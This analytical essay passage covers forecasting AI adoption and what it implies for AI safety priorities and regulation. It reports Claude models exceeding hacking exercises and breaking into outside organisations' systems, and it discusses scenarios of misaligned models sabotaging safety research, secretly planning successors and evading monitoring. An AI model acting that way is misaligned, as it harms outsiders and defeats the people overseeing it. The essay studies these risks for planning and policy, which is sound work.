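The model's default results are far from reality. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to Stargate data centres. The model also gives economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. Adding the obstacles to research and investment at the same time still leaves initial AI investment at around 15% of world output, down from 24%.

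The missing adoption delays are one possible cause of this, but Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main one. Investors may also expect new regulations or taxes, doubt that robots will be able to do physical work, or follow other investors.

The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that GATE omits regulatory, legal and social obstacles, and so leaves out the most interesting questions about a world in which AI does not advance explosively. Some AI researchers instead complain that GATE is too conservative because it doesn't allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions.

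GATE is therefore useful for asking what would be worth automating at a given level of capability. To predict what firms will actually automate, a forecaster would have to add an adoption curve, as Chen did in his model of AI and demand. The forecaster would then have to find the right speed and ceiling for the curve, the same problem Griliches faced.

Other economic forecasts differ partly over this step. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares two forecasts of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5%, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects barely 0.5%. Goldman Sachs assumes investors will pay for whatever works, while the OECD's economists expect licensing, liability and institutional habits to hold back adoption.

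### A staged forecast for AI-drafted radiology reports

Suppose a hospital group wants to know how common AI-drafted radiology reports will be in the United States in December 2034. It could measure the share of scans for which FDA-authorised software writes the full draft and a radiologist checks and signs it. Tools that only flag a single finding don't count. Medicare's payment rule doesn't prevent this use, because a doctor still makes the final reading.

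The closest precedent is the older computer-aided detection software, which radiologists used on about 74% of mammograms 12 years after its approval. A logistic curve that starts at 1% on authorisation and has a ceiling of 90% must have a speed of 0.5 to match that figure. The 1% and the 90% are invented. One technology is a very small reference class, and Medicare paid radiologists extra to use this one.

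The forecast also depends on capability, because the drafts have to save radiologists time, including in hospitals that didn't supply the training data, where models often do worse. In this example, there is a 70% chance that they will, and use stays at 1% if they don't. Both numbers are invented.

AI Frontiers lists device regulation, malpractice liability, insurance payment and state credentialing boards as hurdles for AI in health care, but doesn't estimate how long they delay deployment, so the following probabilities are also invented. The FDA authorises the first product after one year (25%), two years (50%) or four years (25%). Adoption then has a speed of 0.3 (25%), 0.5 (50%) or 0.8 (25%). Adoption could be slower than it was for the mammography software if nobody pays extra for the drafts, or faster because about half of radiologists already use some AI.

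The table shows the share of scans with AI-drafted reports in December 2034 if the drafts are good enough.

| First authorisation | Speed 0.3 | Speed 0.5 | Speed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 8% | 24% | 68% |
| December 2028 | 6% | 17% | 52% |
| December 2030 | 3% | 7% | 19% |

Weighting these nine results by their probabilities, and including the 30% chance that the drafts aren't good enough, gives a median of 7% and an 80% range of 1% to 52%. That range is too wide for planning how many radiologists to hire, but the hospital group can still use it to decide what to try to find out.

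Learning the speed of adoption would remove about 37% of the variance on average. Learning whether the drafts are good enough would remove 26%, and learning the authorisation date only 9%. This ranking is sensitive to the assumed 70% chance that the drafts are good enough. If that chance were 50%, learning whether they are good enough would remove the most variance, at 37%, and the figure for adoption speed would fall to 23%.

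The calculation also treats the authorisation date and the speed of adoption as unrelated. Excellent drafts would probably both lead to earlier authorisation and make hospitals keener to buy, so the top of the range may be too low.

Different methods suit different stages. A prediction market could follow the FDA's decision once it is about a year away, an expert panel could estimate how good the drafts will be, and hospitals' purchasing plans could show adoption several months ahead. These signals should change the forecast:

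- If the FDA authorises a product by December 2027 and a trial in new hospitals shows that it saves radiologists time, the median rises to 24%.
- If the FDA has authorised nothing by December 2030, even the fastest of the three speeds gives no more than 19%.
- If Medicare agrees to pay extra for AI drafts, as it did for computer-aided detection, the higher speeds become more likely.
- If radiologists rewrite most of the drafts, the 1% outcome becomes more likely, however many hospitals have bought the software.
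- If a bad draft leads to a serious missed diagnosis, the FDA could restrict the product, much as California suspended Cruise. The calculation leaves out this risk, so a careful forecaster would lower the estimate a little even before it happened.

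## What deployment forecasts mean for AI safety priorities

If AI spreads through workplaces as slowly as electric motors did, people who work on AI safety may have decades to prepare for some of its risks, but they may have very little time to prepare for those that don't depend on how many people use AI.

| What has to happen first | Example | Does slow public adoption delay it? | Most useful forecast |
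|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company uses a model in its own work | The model sabotages the company's safety research | Not directly | Capability and internal use |
| A few malicious people get access | Terrorists make a pathogen with a model's help | No | When a capable model is available without safeguards |
| Much of society relies on AI | People gradually lose influence over governments and the economy | Yes | Depth of use |

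Bengio and colleagues instead sort risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but it doesn't show which risks would come later if AI spread slowly. A malfunction, for example, could happen in an AI company next month or in a hospital that first buys AI in 2035.

### Harm from a model that only its developer uses

Suppose a company's best model writes most of the code for training its successor and checks other AI agents' work. If the model has acquired goals its developers didn't intend, which researchers call misalignment, it could hide a flaw in the successor's training or approve work it should have flagged, even if the company has no customers.

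In July 2026 Anthropic had not released its most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to that month, treats catastrophic harm from customers' use of a misaligned model as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company.

Nobody has reported a catastrophe of this kind, but models have already affected outsiders during tests. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation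 without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. That result isn't comparable with the rate of nine in 43, because only about 2% of the 481 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were also off in all of these tests. The cases show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone buys it, but not how often it would do so in ordinary internal work.

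Slow public adoption could still delay the risks from AI that companies use internally. AI companies pay for computing power partly from sales, so weak sales would eventually slow the development of new models. So far, however, their revenue has been growing rapidly.

### Harm from a few malicious users

A terrorist group that wants a biological weapon needs a model that can help with the steps it can't work out itself. It would look for such a model as soon as it heard of one, whether accountants were using AI for two hours a week or ten.

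Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei has since written that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for this purpose.

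A company can block a request only if the model runs on computers the company controls. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that a group could run a model such as DeepSeek's on its own hardware, where nobody else would see its requests. The date to forecast is therefore when a model that anyone can download becomes good enough to help with requests a company would block. That depends on how quickly downloadable models catch up with the best ones, which benchmarks can track, and on whether developers keep publishing them. Whether they keep publishing is probably harder to forecast, because a few companies and governments will decide it.

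Even a very helpful model wouldn't supply a laboratory, materials or practical skill. The date such a model becomes available is therefore the earliest an attack using it could happen, and one might come much later or never.

### Harm from wide reliance

Society could also lose control of its future without any attack or rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people's interests because they needed people to take part. A government needs workers to pay taxes and officials to carry out its decisions, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

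Suppose AI does most of the work and the government gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits. Elections might continue, but the government would lose far more by resisting AI companies than by neglecting its citizens. The companies could spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to regain their role. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each firm or ministry would replace some people with cheaper AI, and those that refused would fall behind.

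Governments already look after many people who don't work, such as pensioners, but this is weak evidence of how a government would treat people in a country where almost nobody's work matters. Pensioners vote, and they live in countries that still depend on their children's work.

This process requires deep use as well as wide adoption. A country where everyone used a chatbot only for recipes would still be far from it. Even if AI assists 18% of American work hours in 2030, as the expert panel predicted, people will still do more than four fifths of their work without it. Slow diffusion therefore gives people time to respond to this risk.

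The national average could hide an early problem, though, because an army, a tax authority or a few large banks could depend heavily on AI while most offices barely use it. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that pressure in one part of society spreads to others, so a law that kept people in government jobs might not last if people had lost their economic power. Tracking how many decisions important institutions make without a person would be more useful for forecasting this risk than tracking how many people use chatbots.

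### When low risk depends on limited capability

An AI company can give three reasons a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe: it isn't capable enough, it doesn't have harmful goals, or the company would catch it in time. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses all three. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

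Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but they say they didn't change any conclusions before publication.

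It matters why the risk is low, because limited capability is the most likely of the three reasons to disappear by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it has goals that would lead it to cause one, and a 50% chance that the company would fail to stop it. If these are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.25%. For a later model that is certainly capable, the risk would be 5%, or 20 times as high, even if the company's training and monitoring were as good as before. A more capable model might also be better at evading the monitoring, which would raise the risk further.

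METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments about automated research follow a similar pattern. In May METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because its own tests and other later evidence suggested that the model couldn't do the work. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR considered too small, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. By November, with newer models possibly past Anthropic's early warning threshold, METR was calling the risk "low" instead of "very low".

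It is therefore important to forecast how long AI capabilities will stay limited, but the tests for this are becoming less informative. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

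Companies can't yet rely on alignment tests, though better ones would help. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

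### Alignment, resilience and time to adapt

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, places the main danger inside AI companies. In the scenario, a leading company keeps its strongest model for its own research while the public uses weaker ones. The internal model secretly plans to build a successor that will serve its own goals. Someone who finds this plausible should give priority to alignment, monitoring models inside companies, and outside inspection, and should not expect slow public adoption to reduce the danger much.

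In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, and they expect people to remain in control by limiting what AI systems are allowed to do. The hacking tests are some evidence against this, because the models did things nobody had authorised. But careless setup and missing safeguards contributed, and people can fix those.

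Slow diffusion offers less protection inside AI companies than elsewhere, because their engineers adopted AI agents quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's next progress report found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies. According to METR (2026), agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check.

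Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on institutions. They regard alignment as only one of many defences and call resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they don't think society can depend on every model behaving well. They also criticise people who want to preserve institutions exactly as they are. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, slow clinical trials will hold back the benefits, so Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how regulators could make trials faster while keeping them safe.

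Resilience is neglected, but somebody would also have to show that the available projects work before concluding that the next dollar would do more good there than in alignment. Resilience might do little if a misaligned model gained control of an AI company's research before outsiders noticed. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, as an early warning.

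In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues describe more precisely what resilience work does. Much AI safety work tries to change which capabilities exist or how far they spread, while adaptation reduces the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards. With AI-assisted hacking, for example, a government could deter attackers with punishment, and a hospital could patch its software and keep backups so it can recover from an attack. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to work on the models and defines resilience as society's capacity to adapt.

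Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, is concerned with how long society has to prepare for new AI capabilities. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes her "adaptation buffers" as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available. Some AI safety researchers argue that there are enough terrorists in the world that the most dangerous models must never become widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner considers it more realistic and less authoritarian to use the buffer to prepare.

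Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons show how demanding the stricter approach could be. They have required an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They were feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Advanced AI chips are also hard to make, so governments have some control over who can train the largest models, but they have much less control over models that people have already downloaded.

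The weakness of Toner's approach is that a buffer helps only if defenders can use it in time. Suppose a company's model becomes very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and a model that anyone can download catches up a year later. Software makers use the first model to find the flaws and publish fixes within eight months. If hospitals install the fixes within three months, they finish just before the buffer ends. If they take two years, attackers have more than a year and a half to exploit the flaws.

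In this case slow adoption makes the risk worse, although it is usually a reason to be less worried. The attackers are a few eager adopters, while the defenders are thousands of ordinary organisations that have to install something new. Hospitals that are forecast to be slow to use AI for scheduling, for example, may also be slow to fix their software. Work that speeds up defence is therefore more valuable when organisations adopt slowly.

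Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why they find it hard to see a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. People who fund safety work don't necessarily need one, because some work is useful under both views. For example, fixing flaws in widely used software would hinder human criminals and also limit what a misaligned model could break into.

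### A choice between two projects

When projects compete for the same money, simple arithmetic can show whether a diffusion forecast should affect the choice. Suppose, using invented values, that a foundation can fund one of two projects. Project A improves monitoring inside AI companies and is worth 10 units however quickly the public adopts AI. Project B helps public agencies keep officials in charge of decisions that AI prepares. It is worth 4 units if diffusion is slow and 16 if it is fast, because more agencies would then need it.

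If p is the chance of fast diffusion, the expected value of B is

4(1 − p) + 16p = 4 + 12p

This is greater than 10 when p is above 50%. The last column of the table shows how much the foundation would gain, on average, from learning in advance which way diffusion will go.

| Chance of fast diffusion | Value of A | Expected value of B | Better choice | Value of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
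| 20% | 10 | 6.4 | A | 1.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | Equal | 3 |
| 80% | 10 | 13.6 | B | 1.2 |

At 50%, a foundation with a perfect forecast would choose A half the time and get 10, and choose B half the time and get 16, for an average of 13. Without the forecast, it could expect 10. At 20% or 80%, the forecast is worth less because the foundation would probably have made the right choice anyway.

Real forecasts aren't perfect. A forecast at the 50% point is worth 1.5 units if it is right 75% of the time, but only 0.6 units if it is right 60% of the time. A foundation might reasonably spend some of its money on better adoption data in the first case, but probably not in the second.

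If "fast" means that AI will assist at least 18% of American work hours in 2030, the LEAP panel's median forecast implies about a 50% chance of fast deployment. Extra information is most useful when the chance is near 50%. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected AI to assist about 10% of work hours, which implies a much lower chance and favours A.

All of this assumes the foundation can finish B in time. Suppose instead that B takes eight years and fast diffusion would leave time for only two. Suppose also that most agencies will eventually depend on AI, so a finished B is worth 16 units whether diffusion is slow or fast, and that a quarter-finished project delivers a quarter of the benefit. B would then be worth 16 units if diffusion is slow and 4 if it is fast, so it is better than A when fast diffusion is less than 50% likely. Two foundations with the same forecast of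 how AI will spread could therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about how long the work takes.

Slow diffusion may also let the foundation do both projects, starting with A and then doing B before many agencies depend on AI. If so, slow diffusion affects the order of the projects more than the choice between them. The foundation would still have to start early on anything that takes a long time, such as training officials or changing the law.

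### Rules triggered by capability or by use

Governments must also decide when a rule should take effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends basing that decision on the evidence most relevant to each problem. Security measures should depend on what AI can do and whether this changes the existing danger, while help for workers can depend on what happens in the labour market.

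The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Since 2 August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, however many customers they have. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list is based on use and includes certain systems for hiring, marking exams, judging creditworthiness, policing and border control. A language model that drafts an email isn't on the list, but a system that uses the same model to rank job applicants is. The rules for these uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were late.

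A 16-month delay to a rule matters less if employers and public agencies are slow to adopt the systems it covers. The same delay to a rule about dangerous capabilities could outlast the whole adaptation buffer.

Rules for specific uses of AI can target a problem closely and leave harmless uses alone, but they don't protect against a model that a company uses only to develop its next one. The EU AI Act largely exempts research and development before a product goes on the market. A list of uses can also miss those its drafters didn't foresee. For example, the Act's high-risk list doesn't mention AI companions.

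Capability-based rules can apply before anyone is harmed, but they require measuring capability. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough substitute for capability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, so a newer model below a computing-power threshold could be more capable than an older one above it.

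Direct measures of capability are open to interpretation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners should revise their assumptions when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or when it substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. The agents METR studied may already have met the first condition on work that is easy to check, but not on work in general. To apply the second, a regulator would have to decide whether the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude "led" counts as "substantially automated".

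Companies that write their own thresholds can change them. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised the company for adopting a second safety framework that he says contains nothing binding about internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when tests keep going out of date, but outsiders have less reason to rely on a rule that the company can loosen under commercial pressure.

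A capability threshold for gradual disempowerment would probably apply too early and to the wrong people, because the danger comes from how institutions use AI. A government could instead require a public review once AI makes, say, a fifth of an agency's decisions without an official looking at them. That would work only if agencies started counting such decisions now, while the number is still small.
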